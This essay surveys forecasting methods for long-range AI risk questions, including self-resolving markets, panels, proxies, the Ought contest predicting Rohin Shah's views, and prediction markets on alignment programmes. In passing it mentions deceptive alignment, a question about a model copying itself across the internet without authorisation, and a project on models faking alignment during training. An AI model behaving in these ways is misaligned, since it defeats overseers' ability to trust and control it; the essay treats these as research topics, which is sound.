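*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters without anyone observing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each entry there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast is then used in place of the actual outcome. Earlier forecasters gain if they moved the market toward the final forecast and lose if they moved it away, except for the last few, who get a flat fee.

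If the market stood at q₀, a forecaster moved it to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Someone who moves the market from 5% to 10% earns 0.036 if the final forecast is 12% and loses 0.017 if it is 5%. Someone who repeats the 5% forecast earns nothing in either case.

Forecasters might still try to mislead the people who come after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being worthwhile if enough others follow, because each brings new evidence and any one person's influence fades. The number required depends on how good the evidence is. If each forecaster has a clue that is right 90% of the time, the paper's formula implies that 11 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that nobody can expect the final forecast to differ from their own belief by more than one percentage point. It takes 45 if the clues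 are right 70% of the time, and 149 if they are right 60% of the time. Clues about extinction are probably weak, and one percentage point is a large difference when the competing estimates are 0.4% and 3%.

The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior (the probability they would give before seeing any evidence) and that their clues are independent once the truth is fixed. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes differing priors as an unsolved problem and also notes that the last trader has great power. If one camp starts near 0.1% and another near 20%, the payments may depend mostly on which camp the last forecaster belongs to. If everyone starts from the same mistaken prior, the final forecast will probably be wrong too, and people who correct it lose money.

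Srinivasan and colleagues offered only theory and called for experiments. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* had already tested a simpler kind of self-resolving market in an experiment. It found the average accuracy of these markets practically equivalent to that of otherwise identical ones that paid out on real events. That is encouraging, but traders may bet as usual when they can form a sensible view of an ordinary event. They have less evidence for forming a view about extinction, and Lehmann likens a market that pays out according to its own closing price to a bubble.

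A newer design tries to tie the payout to something outsiders can inspect. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts. After a set number of pieces has been submitted, the market picks an answer by a lottery that favours the answer with more evidence behind it. In the main example, the market asks which AI model is better at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. So far this is theory too. It is also hard to see what would serve as a test question for extinction, since someone would have to decide whether an argument about AI takeover counts as one piece of evidence or ten. If everyone looked for evidence in the same places, the market would reward the resulting bias, but a critic could read the evidence and point out what was missing.

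### Forecasts of later forecasts

A long-range question can also be replaced by a chain of shorter ones. For example, forecasters in 2027 could predict the probability of extinction by 2100 that a panel will give in 2032. They would be scored in 2032, when a new group would predict the probability a panel will give in 2037. This works because a rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who sees a 30% chance that new evidence will move the panel to 10%, and a 70% chance that it will move the panel to 1%, should predict 3.7% now.

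Unlike reciprocal scoring, chaining rewards forecasters for predicting how opinion will change. A forecaster who spots a mistake that everyone else makes today is rewarded if later evidence exposes it, but loses if the panel in 2032 still makes the same mistake.

The method also misses any catastrophe that happens before the next link. The 2032 panel will meet only if humanity survives until then, so the 2027 forecasters have no reason to consider extinction before 2032. For somebody who expects dangerous AI by then, this is most of the risk. Sempere adds that each link makes the forecasts more indirect and gives the organisers more work. Lehmann found an earlier experiment on long-term forecasting, which scored people partly against others' reports, of little help. Its participants did worse on average than random guessing, and none of its questions were long-term.

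### Panels that rule on vague questions

Some forecasting questions have answers that nobody publishes. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, suggests a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate when a question was due to be resolved. The council might estimate how much computation went into the largest training run so far, or how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI models by 2040. The spending figure would be hard to determine because the line between state and private spending in China is unclear and the government probably wouldn't disclose it.

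A council helps when the facts exist but putting them together takes judgement. The list also includes the question of how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover would come from the first training run 10 or 100 times the size of GPT-4's. According to a note beside this question, asking the council would somewhat defeat the point, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. Forecasters would then also earn money for predicting the council's mistakes.

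### Near-term proxies

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also recommend forecasting clusters of early-warning signs. Each sign should be closely related to the long-range outcome but only loosely related to the other signs, so that together they provide more information. Forecasters then receive ordinary scores within a few years, and an error about the signs worsens their scores even if everyone makes it. Finding such signs for AI risk is a separate problem.

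Lehmann describes choice-matching, which uses a near-term question to reward honesty about a distant one. In his example, people predict what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Organisers group people by their answers about 2100, then pay each person partly for their own accuracy about 2030 and partly for their group's. A fusion sceptic who expects other sceptics to be right about 2030 has a reason to join their group by answering honestly about 2100.

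The method depends on people seeing a firm connection between the two questions, and often they don't. A study in Warsaw paired residents' willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to donate to reforestation. In a survey, only 54% of people thought the two went together, and 25% thought that people more willing to pay for one would be less willing to pay for the other.

Nobody can score forecasters' beliefs about which events come before extinction. If all the forecasters wrongly believe that a certain kind of AI accident comes before a catastrophe, they can predict the accidents perfectly, earn the full reward and still be wrong about the danger.

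## Why did some researchers judge forecasting a poor fit for alignment questions?

Some of the sharpest critics of crowd forecasting on AI are good forecasters themselves. Lifland and Sempere, who have both worked with Samotsvety, have doubts about the rewards for forecasters, but they also think the method suits the subject badly even when everyone is trying hard. Some of their objections apply to any attempt to predict the future of AI. Others apply only to using a crowd, or to how platforms run the crowd, and those are easier to fix.

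### Defining the question

Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" that forecasters could be asked about. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, which drew on Yagudin's early input, Sempere says question writers can either leave the term loose and accept that people will forecast slightly different things, or do the hard work of defining it precisely. "Existential risk" has the same problem. If it includes losing most of humanity's potential, someone has to define that potential. Whether AI "goes well" depends on whether the outcome is compared with extinction or with the best future humanity could have had.

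More ordinary terms, such as "leading labs", are also hard to define. A list of today's leading labs might soon miss a newcomer and might already miss a Chinese company. Sempere proposes counting any lab that, within the past two years, has done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time. This definition works only while somebody keeps good records of the largest runs.

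The same definition appears in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023. It measures how much labour AI has automated by comparing all the hours people worked in 2023 with the hours they would later need to produce the same things or close substitutes. An ordering screen at McDonald's therefore counts as automation, even though a waiter might be friendlier. But if a restaurant owner redesigns the whole menu around what machines do well, it is hard to say which of the old jobs the machines have replaced. According to the list, resolving such a question might take a small research project.

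Questions about alignment research are harder still. One on the list is whether, by 2025, 2030 or 2050, researchers will have an interpretability method that can systematically predict whether a large AI model misbehaves. The model must have cost more than $10 million to train. The researchers who wrote the question left a resolution council to judge what counts as an "interpretability method", but suggested it should mean inspecting the model's neurons and activations rather than running the model to see what it does. They thought this was one of the questions that would suit a tournament, but one council might say yes after a single striking demonstration, while another might wait for a method that works on every model.

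A related question is how much each $10 million spent on interpretability would raise the chance of a "yes" by 2040. No event can settle that because, as with any pair of conditional forecasts, forecasters can observe the outcome under only one of the two conditions.

A third example concerns "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to accurately report the information it has learned, even when its overseers can't check. The question is whether anyone will propose a solution that the researchers who posed the problem judge more than 90% likely to work. This question can be resolved, but the result depends on how confident those researchers are, and they could be wrong.

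Lifland ran into the same problem when he tried to turn an argument into forecasts. Writing as elifland, he was debating whether society would deal with deceptive alignment without help from people worried about existential risk. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. One of his forecasts was a 60% chance that in January 2030 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, would believe the danger would have been at least 50% higher if those people had never worked on it. A disagreement about how society would respond had become a forecast of one researcher's opinion about a counterfactual. Lifland remarked that turning disagreements into good questions is hard and time-consuming.

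Sometimes a question is ambiguous even though the event is clear. One question on the list is how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computation is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. The answer depends on how careful its developers are. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 1% if they are careful and 20% if they are careless, and thinks there is a 30% chance they are careless. The forecaster could assume the most typical scenario, careful developers, and answer 1%, or average over both scenarios and answer 6.7%. According to the paper, the first reading is easier to think about, but each forecaster will have a different typical scenario in mind.

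Any method of prediction runs into these difficulties. An expert who writes a report on human-level AI also has to decide what the phrase means, and a vague report may just make the problem harder to see than a forecasting question would. But vagueness is a bigger problem for a crowd. An expert can take three pages to explain a concept and revise it as the argument develops, while a hundred forecasters need fixed wording before they start, and a judge has to be able to apply it years later. Sempere suspected that, as a result, questions closer to a real decision, such as whether a research agenda will succeed, tend to make worse forecasting questions.

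### Long arguments and short visits

Predicting whether a model trained to please its overseers will learn to deceive them requires reasoning through how training works, what the model could learn from it and which of those possibilities is most likely, rather than extrapolating a trend. Forecasters rarely have time for that. Sempere points out that Metaculus' scoring encouraged people to forecast on many questions, and that platforms pay badly or not at all. Forecasting therefore tends to be a hobby, which people drop as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable.

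Lifland followed the incentives on Metaculus and spent several months forecasting every question due to resolve within a year and a half, to climb the leaderboard. He later decided that he should have looked deeply into a few important ones. In 2021, he listed getting forecasters to spend time on important questions as one of three bottlenecks, along with writing such questions and getting forecasters to collaborate. Platforms gave all questions roughly equal weight, although some mattered orders of magnitude more than others. He gave the example of animal welfare questions from Rethink Priorities, a research group that could have acted on the answers. Each attracted 25 to 45 forecasters, but the person who wrote the questions had also written most of the comments. Lifland suspected that most of the other forecasters had skimmed the question and slightly adjusted the crowd's existing forecast.

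Forecasters also hurry for a statistical reason. A co-founder of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, explained in 2024 that a tournament needs 30 or more questions to separate skill from luck, and adding questions leaves less time to think about each one. At ten hours a question, 30 questions would take 300 hours, or almost two months of full-time work. Even in an FRI project that centred on a single question about AI catastrophe by 2100, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each.

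How much this matters depends on what limits accuracy. For many geopolitical questions, another week of thought may not help much, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts these with a question like whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone brilliant who understood AI deeply might be able to work out whether scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, will continue to hold. If so, a few people with deep understanding could forecast better than a large crowd with shallow knowledge, and averaging everyone's forecasts would lose some of that advantage.

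Lifland made a similar point in 2024. Deciding whether to fund an organisation involves implicitly forecasting what the grant will achieve, but Lifland thought most people would expect grantmakers to do this better than superforecasters. A chess player is obviously the right person to forecast the best move in a chess game. Lifland was unsure where long-range questions about AI fall on the spectrum between geopolitics and chess.

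Some historical evidence favours the specialists. Sempere quotes Dan Luu's review of past predictions, in which Luu found that the relatively accurate predictors understood their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. People who applied one big idea to everything did badly, whether or not the idea was right. AI researchers can do this too, so the evidence doesn't imply that all of them are good forecasters.

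An organiser can encourage forecasters to spend longer on each question by asking fewer questions, paying people properly or giving important questions more weight on the leaderboard, all of which would address Lifland's complaint. It is harder to supply the research that forecasters need. Lifland originally pictured a crowd weighing up work that specialists had already done, so that work has to exist first. In a 2026 reply to Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, accepted much of this. He said that forecasting research is at its best alongside in-depth reports, ideally by a few experts who disagree with each other, and that for most major topics those reports often don't exist.

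### When nobody has thought of the answer

Forecasters usually think of themselves as approximately Bayesian. They start with a set of hypotheses, give each a probability and shift the probabilities as evidence comes in. The standard formula for doing this is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is a hypothesis and E is the new evidence. If P(H) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. A hypothesis that nobody has thought of is in much the same position.

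Sempere suspects that in AI, the true hypothesis is often missing from the ones forecasters consider. For example, a forecaster in 2012 might have expected advanced AI to come either from programs that reason with explicit logic or from agents that learn by playing games. Evidence could have moved this forecaster from one view to the other, but not to a third they hadn't considered, that it would come from systems that learn by predicting text from the internet. Sempere notes that neither observers in general nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on alignment for years, predicted the rise of large language models.

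A large crowd is more likely to include someone who has thought of the right answer, but the aggregate forecast may barely reflect it. If 5 forecasters out of 100 see a danger that the rest have missed, and they put the risk at 50% while everyone else says 1%, the median is still 1% and the mean is about 3.5%.

*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that forecasting is good at evaluating hypotheses but shouldn't be expected to produce them. On this view, somebody must decide what deserves attention and which possibilities to consider before a question appears on a forecasting platform.

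A related problem is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare a new one. A commenter on Abramovitch's post complained that the superforecasters hired to answer questions about AI had no inside view of it, meaning no model of their own of how the technology works, and had fallen back on reference classes. The commenter thought people had always chosen these badly for AGI. Another forecaster replied that the professionals Metaculus picks, some of whom work in AI, expect much more dramatic change than the superforecasters do. That suggests part of the problem is recruitment, which an organiser can change.

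The rest of the difficulty applies to every method. Sempere warns against abandoning forecasting for an alternative such as scenario planning, which might assume even more about the shape of events and offer no way to notice that all the scenarios are wrong, whereas forecasters who keep being surprised at least get bad scores. He suggests writing hypotheses down, tracking the evidence for each and adding new ones as they turn up, even though a perfect Bayesian would have had them all from the start. He hopes this might help people see things coming six months to two years earlier.

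### Why forecasters keep their reasons to themselves

Lifland noticed that when he explained his reasoning on Metaculus, the crowd moved toward his forecast. He considered himself altruistic, but he was also competitive, so he stopped explaining because that was better for his ranking.

Forecasting contests can reward people for withholding their reasoning. Suppose the crowd says 50% and one forecaster has good reason to believe 80%. If that forecaster is right about the probability and keeps quiet, their expected Brier score is 0.16 and the crowd's is 0.25, where lower is better. If they publish a convincing argument, everyone moves to 80% and expects a score of 0.16. The crowd's forecast is much better and the forecaster's own expected score is unchanged, but their lead of 0.09 is gone. In a contest for rank or prize money, only the lead matters. Larger prizes therefore strengthen the incentive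 to keep quiet, although they may also be the best way to get people to spend more time on their forecasts.

Making people comment doesn't solve this. When Metaculus began requiring three comments from each participant in its AI tournament, Lifland found most of them brief and uninformative. He suggested prizes for insightful comments, including those that change other people's forecasts, and a delay of perhaps two weeks before rivals could read them. He and Sempere both suggested putting forecasters into competing teams, so that they gain by explaining things to their teammates. Tetlock's superforecasters worked in teams and did very well.

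Rosenberg says that prediction markets also discourage people from sharing their reasons, and prefers to pay experts and forecasters directly. Traders do have good reason to keep quiet while buying, but they may want to explain their reasoning afterwards, because a persuasive argument, even a misleading one, would push the price up.

This objection is mostly about competition. An expert writing a think tank report wants people to read the argument, and crowd forecasters could want the same if they were paid for it.

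### Are the reasons worth more than the number?

FutureSearch's co-founder thought that most of the value of forecasting was being lost in this way. While working at Google and then Metaculus, the co-founder had hosted dozens of talks in which top forecasters worked through a question. The forecasters' models were often simple and clever, such as the rule of thumb that defenders have a three-to-fivefold military advantage over invaders. Some speakers said they had spent more time preparing the talk than they did on a typical tournament question with a big prize, but the tournament's audience never saw anything like these talks.

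Published forecasts often leave out this kind of detail. When Good Judgment asked 50 superforecasters about the origins of COVID-19, its report mentioned that they had used base rates and scientific evidence but did not specify them. A 2024 Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities included forecasts from the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, and a few of their points of disagreement. It gave no complete argument for any of the numbers, so a reader who thought one was too low could not check the reasoning behind it.

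The co-founder wanted forecasters to publish their reasons, their models and the facts they relied on, with sources. Models are especially useful because a reader can change one part and see how the result changes. Joe Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to catastrophe. If a reader thinks one step is twice as likely as Carlsmith does, the final risk doubles, and both know where they disagree.

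FutureSearch has a commercial interest in this argument, since it provides forecasts to clients and promotes its AI system as showing the facts and models behind them. But Lifland had complained about missing reasons three years earlier. Their absence is also a problem for anyone who combines forecasts, because extremizing an average makes sense only if the forecasters have different evidence, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether they do.

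Some forecasts are useful without explanation. A reader of the FutureSearch essay gave the examples of weather and election forecasts, and forecasts that show what people believe or where they disagree. The co-founder liked the examples but doubted that all of them were useful for decisions, since a campaign deciding where to advertise needs a model of how voters behave. For AI, whether a forecast needs an explanation depends on the decision. A company scheduling a security upgrade can make good use of a distribution of dates alone, but a researcher choosing an agenda will want to know why its chances look poor.

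Lifland, commenting as elifland, agreed with most of the essay but objected to how it used the word "forecasting". He said that almost any intellectual task can be made to end in a probability, so calling all of it forecasting is confusing. He thought the essay's real argument was that AI safety needed in-depth research more than superforecasting, though he thought each might help the other.

### Scenarios and expert reports

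Lifland changed his own work accordingly. He helped write AI 2027, a 2025 scenario with two endings that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its systems advance from superhuman programmers to superintelligence. The scenario rests on quantitative forecasts. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he discusses several of them, including how fast computing resources and the length of tasks AI can complete will grow. Unlike in a tournament, a small team spent a long time fitting the forecasts into one story.

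Lifland gave his current view in a 2026 comment on Abramovitch's post, which argued that charitable funders should stop paying for forecasting. He broadly agreed if Abramovitch meant forecasting in which many people each spend a little time on a well-defined question and most of the value is in the resulting number. He said its track record so far "isn't great", but thought it could plausibly become quite useful as AGI gets closer. He thought important questions might then be easier to define and need fewer steps of conceptual reasoning. There would also be many smaller questions to cover, and forecasters would have better trends and base rates because the events would be nearer. AI systems might do some of the work. For now, he was much more excited about AI 2027 and Open Philanthropy's long "worldview investigations". He thought their main value was in things like new frameworks for thinking,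 and that the specific numbers were less important.

He is not neutral about AI 2027, and scenarios have weaknesses that forecasting was designed to avoid. A detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers may not adjust for this. Abramovitch picked a passage in which robots have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and offered to bet that they would occupy less than 20% of it even by the end of 2032. Lifland also thought they probably wouldn't reach 20% by then, but gave it perhaps a 33% chance. With a forecasting question, readers would have seen that probability from the start.

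Abramovitch worried that predictions like this would make people concerned about AI safety look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland shared this worry, but said many readers understood that the scenario wasn't a confident prediction of particular dates, and were judging it by whether events were moving in its direction or were closer to it than they had expected. That is a reasonable way to judge a scenario, though it is a much less strict test than a Brier score.

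In 2023, Sempere compared forecasting with a longer list of alternatives, including books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports from Open Philanthropy and various think tanks, discussions on the forum LessWrong, and deferring to prominent intellectuals. He didn't think any of them was great, and concluded that forecasting "does OK" by comparison. He thought it would do worse than trusting a brilliant theorist who understood how AI will develop, and suggested Eric Drexler "on a good day". But someone has to know in advance which theorist to trust, and when. Forecasting at least provides some evidence about whom to trust, although that evidence comes from short-range questions. Sempere calls it a Faustian bargain to weight people's long-range forecasts by their short-range scores, because skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. He also mentions combining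 the best short-range forecasters' numbers with the most convincing theoretical views.

Lifland suggested a more direct combination in 2024. A specialist would write a detailed report on a particular danger, and reviewers who knew the field or had excellent forecasting records, ideally both, would criticise it and add their own probabilities. Superforecasters had already done something like this with Carlsmith's report, but the result didn't seem very useful to Lifland. He thought better reviewers might help, but wasn't sure the process would be more useful than the informal comments such reports usually get.

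## Can forecasters predict what alignment researchers will conclude?

Lifland wanted crowds to weigh research that specialists had already done, but often that research doesn't exist. One way around this is to have forecasters predict what a trusted person would conclude after investigating a question properly. That person then investigates a random sample of the questions, and their conclusions resolve those questions. For the rest, the crowd's predictions are used in place of an investigation.

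Forecasters don't know which claims will be checked, so they have a reason to take every one seriously. Suppose there are 100 claims and each takes 45 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 75 hours, while checking eight would take six. If the organiser also makes the prize for each checked claim 12.5 times larger, forecasters can expect to earn as much as if every claim were checked. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method always has someone check some of the claims.

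### Predicting a fact-checker

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tried this on claims about economic history. The trusted person was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she tests a book by checking a few of its claims. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution, and added an eleventh about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. For each claim, she rated its importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a prior, a first guess at how likely she would think the claim was after ten more hours of research. She gave each prior as a distribution between 0% and 100% to show how unsure she was.

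Nineteen forecasters, recruited mostly through effective altruism events and forecasting platforms, then predicted what Van Nostrand would say about each claim after spending about 45 minutes on it. They received a base fee plus a payment that depended on how far they beat the crowd's average, and they wrote comments explaining their reasoning. Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them.

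She read the forecasters' comments before ruling, because the organisers also wanted to know whether the comments would save her time. To avoid swaying her, the organisers removed all probabilities and opinions and left only facts and sources. From one comment, they kept the point that the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the power of the monarchy and raised that of merchants, but cut the commenter's view that the claim was probably true. After ruling, she read the full comments and did not change any of her decisions.

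The average of the forecasts had a log score of −0.5 (base 2), about what someone would get for giving a 70% probability to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's three-minute priors scored around −4, equivalent to giving such an event about 6%. So the crowd predicted her conclusions far better than she had. But three-minute priors are easy to beat, and the organisers suspected that much of the gain came from averaging several people's distributions, which produced a wider and less overconfident one.

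The study also compared the forecasters with Van Nostrand's own research. The forecasters reduced uncertainty a little under 90% as much as she did and cost 20% more, counting the value of their time but not the organisers'. That is about 73% as much reduction per unit of cost, so on these figures it would have been better to ask her instead.

The method could become much cheaper, because most of the value came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If every forecaster cost the same, two would cost about an eighth as much as Van Nostrand. However, the first forecaster was often one of the best in the group, which an organiser can't count on. Later forecasters could also see the existing average and may have stuck close to it.

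A second group, recruited through an online piecework site, did badly. They earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for each of the top three. Their log score was also about −4, and their average would have been a worse guide than Van Nostrand's priors. They spent less effort, and nobody told them that she would be the judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to skill.

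Lagerros and colleagues acknowledged that the results could support little, calling the project an exploration rather than an experiment, and an existence proof at best. They had made several decisions as they went along, added the second group after the first had finished, and doubled the payments after seeing that their scoring had been too harsh. The sample was also very small, with eight claims from one book judged by one person. Van Nostrand later spent another three hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others after a week. Her conclusions were highly consistent, which suggests that her method was reliable but doesn't show that she was right.

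### Predicting an alignment researcher

The closest test on an alignment question was a contest held in July 2020 by Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using AI to support reasoning. Contestants predicted how Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, would change his mind about when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Shah chose this question because a company is unlikely to accept the cost of a safer technique, and a government is unlikely to require one, unless prestigious researchers agree that the risk is real.

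Shah's definition involved an imaginary survey in which he would talk each year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. Among those whose work related to AGI, he would calculate the share who understood the main safety concerns and agreed that at least one of them had to be solved before anyone built superintelligent AGI. The question was when that share would reach half.

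He spent about 30 minutes on his prior. He expected AI with roughly human-level reasoning in about 20 years, an alarming incident a few years before that, and a consensus one to ten years after the incident. He gave a 0.1% chance that a majority already agreed, about 35% that a majority would agree within 20 years, 30% that it would happen later in the century, and the remaining 35% to after 2100 or never.

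Contestants could post arguments and sources, and had to predict Shah's posterior, the distribution he would hold after reading everyone's comments. He planned to spend two to five hours on it. Ought awarded $200 for the closest prediction and another $200 by a lottery in which a comment's chances depended on how much it had changed Shah's thinking.

In the end, he raised the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance that a majority would agree only after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. Ought described the result as a bit more optimistic overall and more uncertain.

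Ethan Perez made the closest prediction. Perez quadrupled Shah's probability for 2020 to 2022, raised it by 20% for the following decade and by 15% for 2033 to 2040, and cut it by 10% for everything later. Perez based these figures on the number of comments pointing each way, their upvotes, and an expectation that Shah's forecast wouldn't change much. Shah raised the probability of "after 2100 or never", and Perez won partly by cutting it less than other contestants did.

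A rough calculation shows what the contest rewarded. Ought measured the distance between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. If r is the share that Shah finally gave to each period and f is the share a contestant predicted, one way to write it is

distance = Σ r ln(r / f)

Grouped into three outcomes, Shah's prior was 0.1% for "already", 64.9% for "later this century" and 35% for "after 2100 or never". His posterior was 3%, 57% and 40%. A contestant who submitted the prior unchanged would have been 0.08 away from the posterior. One who raised only "already" to 3%, taking the difference from "later this century", would have been 0.005 away. The contest used more detailed distributions, but on these figures over 90% of the distance came from the estimate for "already". Shah said during the discussion that his 0.1% had been "way too confident",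 so much of what contestants had to predict was that he would correct one careless estimate.

The comments may have been more useful than the predictions. Perez pointed out that researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, tended to take safety concerns more seriously than researchers in language processing. He recognised only one of the 100 most cited language researchers as probably sympathetic to those concerns. Shah hadn't considered this, and it lowered his probability for the next five to ten years. Many other comments raised points he had already taken into account, and he found it hard to know what to do with them. He said it would have been easier if people had given a probability for a particular number of years.

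Ought hoped that someone like Shah would eventually need to evaluate the arguments in depth for only one question in ten. For the other nine, he would skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted posterior as his own view. We can't estimate how often this would mislead him from one contest with one question. That autumn LessWrong also used Ought's forecasting tool to poll its readers on AGI, but they gave their own probabilities rather than predicting anyone's later judgement.

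### Opinion and truth

Perez's entry also shows that a contestant's own view can differ from their forecast of Shah's. Perez argued that consensus would arrive about five years later than Shah's prior implied, yet predicted that Shah would become more optimistic, because most of the other comments were more optimistic. This was the right approach, since a contestant who put their own view into the forecast would have done worse, however good the view was. Another contestant admitted to aiming for first place instead of the lowest expected error, and complained that some contestants seemed to confuse their own beliefs with Shah's.

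The gap between opinion and truth matters most when the thing in question is unlikely. Wentworth's proposal in *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* led to a market on whether the reader called tailcalled would think, by 20 October 2026, that Wentworth's natural abstractions programme had achieved something important. In September 2024 it stood at 27%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of a real achievement, that tailcalled would recognise one 90% of the time, and that tailcalled would wrongly see one 20% of the time if there was none. The correct price would be

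0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

So a price of 27% can be correct when there is only a 10% chance that the research has worked. If that chance were only 1%, the correct price would still be about 21%, nearly all of it from the chance that the judge wrongly declares success. Predictions of what a researcher will think about extinction have the same weakness, except that nobody knows how often the researcher is wrong.

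For some purposes, people need the judge's opinion itself. A researcher choosing what to read next month would like to know what they'll later wish they had read. A funder who already trusts Van Nostrand's judgement might be glad to get most of it for an eighth of the price. The designs can show whether a crowd can predict these opinions. To find out whether the judge is right, organisers would have to include questions that are later settled without relying on the judge.

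Lagerros and colleagues suggested using several judges, or asking forecasters what they believe themselves as well as what they predict the judge will believe. Someone who predicts a judge accurately and still disagrees probably understands the judge's reasoning and may know something the judge doesn't. Asking for both would have made use of Perez's dissent, which the contest could reward only through the lottery for comments.

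### Why Ought moved on

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) explains that the organisation was interested in more than forecasts. Training an AI system to imitate people probably wouldn't take it far beyond human ability, and training it on results requires quick feedback, which long-range forecasts don't provide. A system that helped people make such forecasts would therefore be a good test of whether they could safely delegate their thinking to AI. Elicit was Ought's forecasting tool at the time.

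In *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, posted two months later, jungofthewon (2020) invited people to try a different kind of Elicit, built on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June. Byun and Stuhlmüller, both of Ought, describe it as an assistant that helps researchers search, summarise and understand scientific papers.

In 2022, Ought explained why it had abandoned Ergo, its software library for combining people's forecasts with statistical models. While working on forecasting, the team had realised that for many questions the bottleneck was the research and reasoning behind a good forecast, not the forecasting infrastructure, so they decided to work on that instead. They were still excited about projects like Ergo, and offered a few hours of advice to anyone who built a successor with at least five regular users.

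### Markets on alignment programmes

Most markets on alignment research also depend on somebody's opinion, and the ones that have resolved were not very demanding tests. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* relied on the judgment of one of the field's best-known pessimists, and its *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* relied on that of the question's writer, who promised not to bet. Both resolved "no" in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team. The rules of Yudkowsky's market covered disbandment, so nobody had to assess the research to resolve it. By June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical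 challenges* gave a 1% chance that the company would announce success by the original deadline.

In its programme on "heuristic arguments", the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to formalise reasoning that makes a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. Manifold hosted a prediction market on whether the programme's main open problem would still be unsolved by 2026. According to Manifold, the market resolved "yes" in January 2026 after Jacob Hilton of ARC confirmed that the problem was still unsolved. The question was easier to resolve because it was about a specific problem whose status ARC's researchers would know.

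A broader market shows how much harder it is to judge whether a programme matters. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* resolves "yes" if Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, publicly says something to that effect, or if the programme fails but leads to an important advance. It resolves "no" if the mathematics succeeds but people don't consider it directly applicable to alignment.

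Someone who always bet against a breakthrough would have won in all three of these resolved markets, so the results don't show whether traders can recognise a programme that will succeed. The markets were also small, apart from those on famous names. The resolved ARC market had 17 traders and the one on natural abstractions had 29. Someone on tailcalled's market complained that adding prize money hadn't increased trading.

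In a much larger Manifold market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful*, 789 traders have bet on whether anyone will have found a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The probability stood at 26% in May 2026. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts by hand. Nor would finding that a model had learned a statistical method from before 2006. Yudkowsky is again the judge, so traders have to predict both what interpretability researchers will discover and whether he will think it is new.

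In 2025, the startup Geodesic asked people to bet on nine proposed student projects. Its markets used five outcomes, including 50 upvotes for a post on LessWrong, a paper within nine months and acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, so no individual had to judge the results. Geodesic chose the highest-ranked project from each of three groups. One studies whether AI models that only pretend to be aligned during training keep their original goals. Another studies models' ability to monitor their own internal states, and the third studies models that resist extending what they learn to tasks humans can't oversee well.

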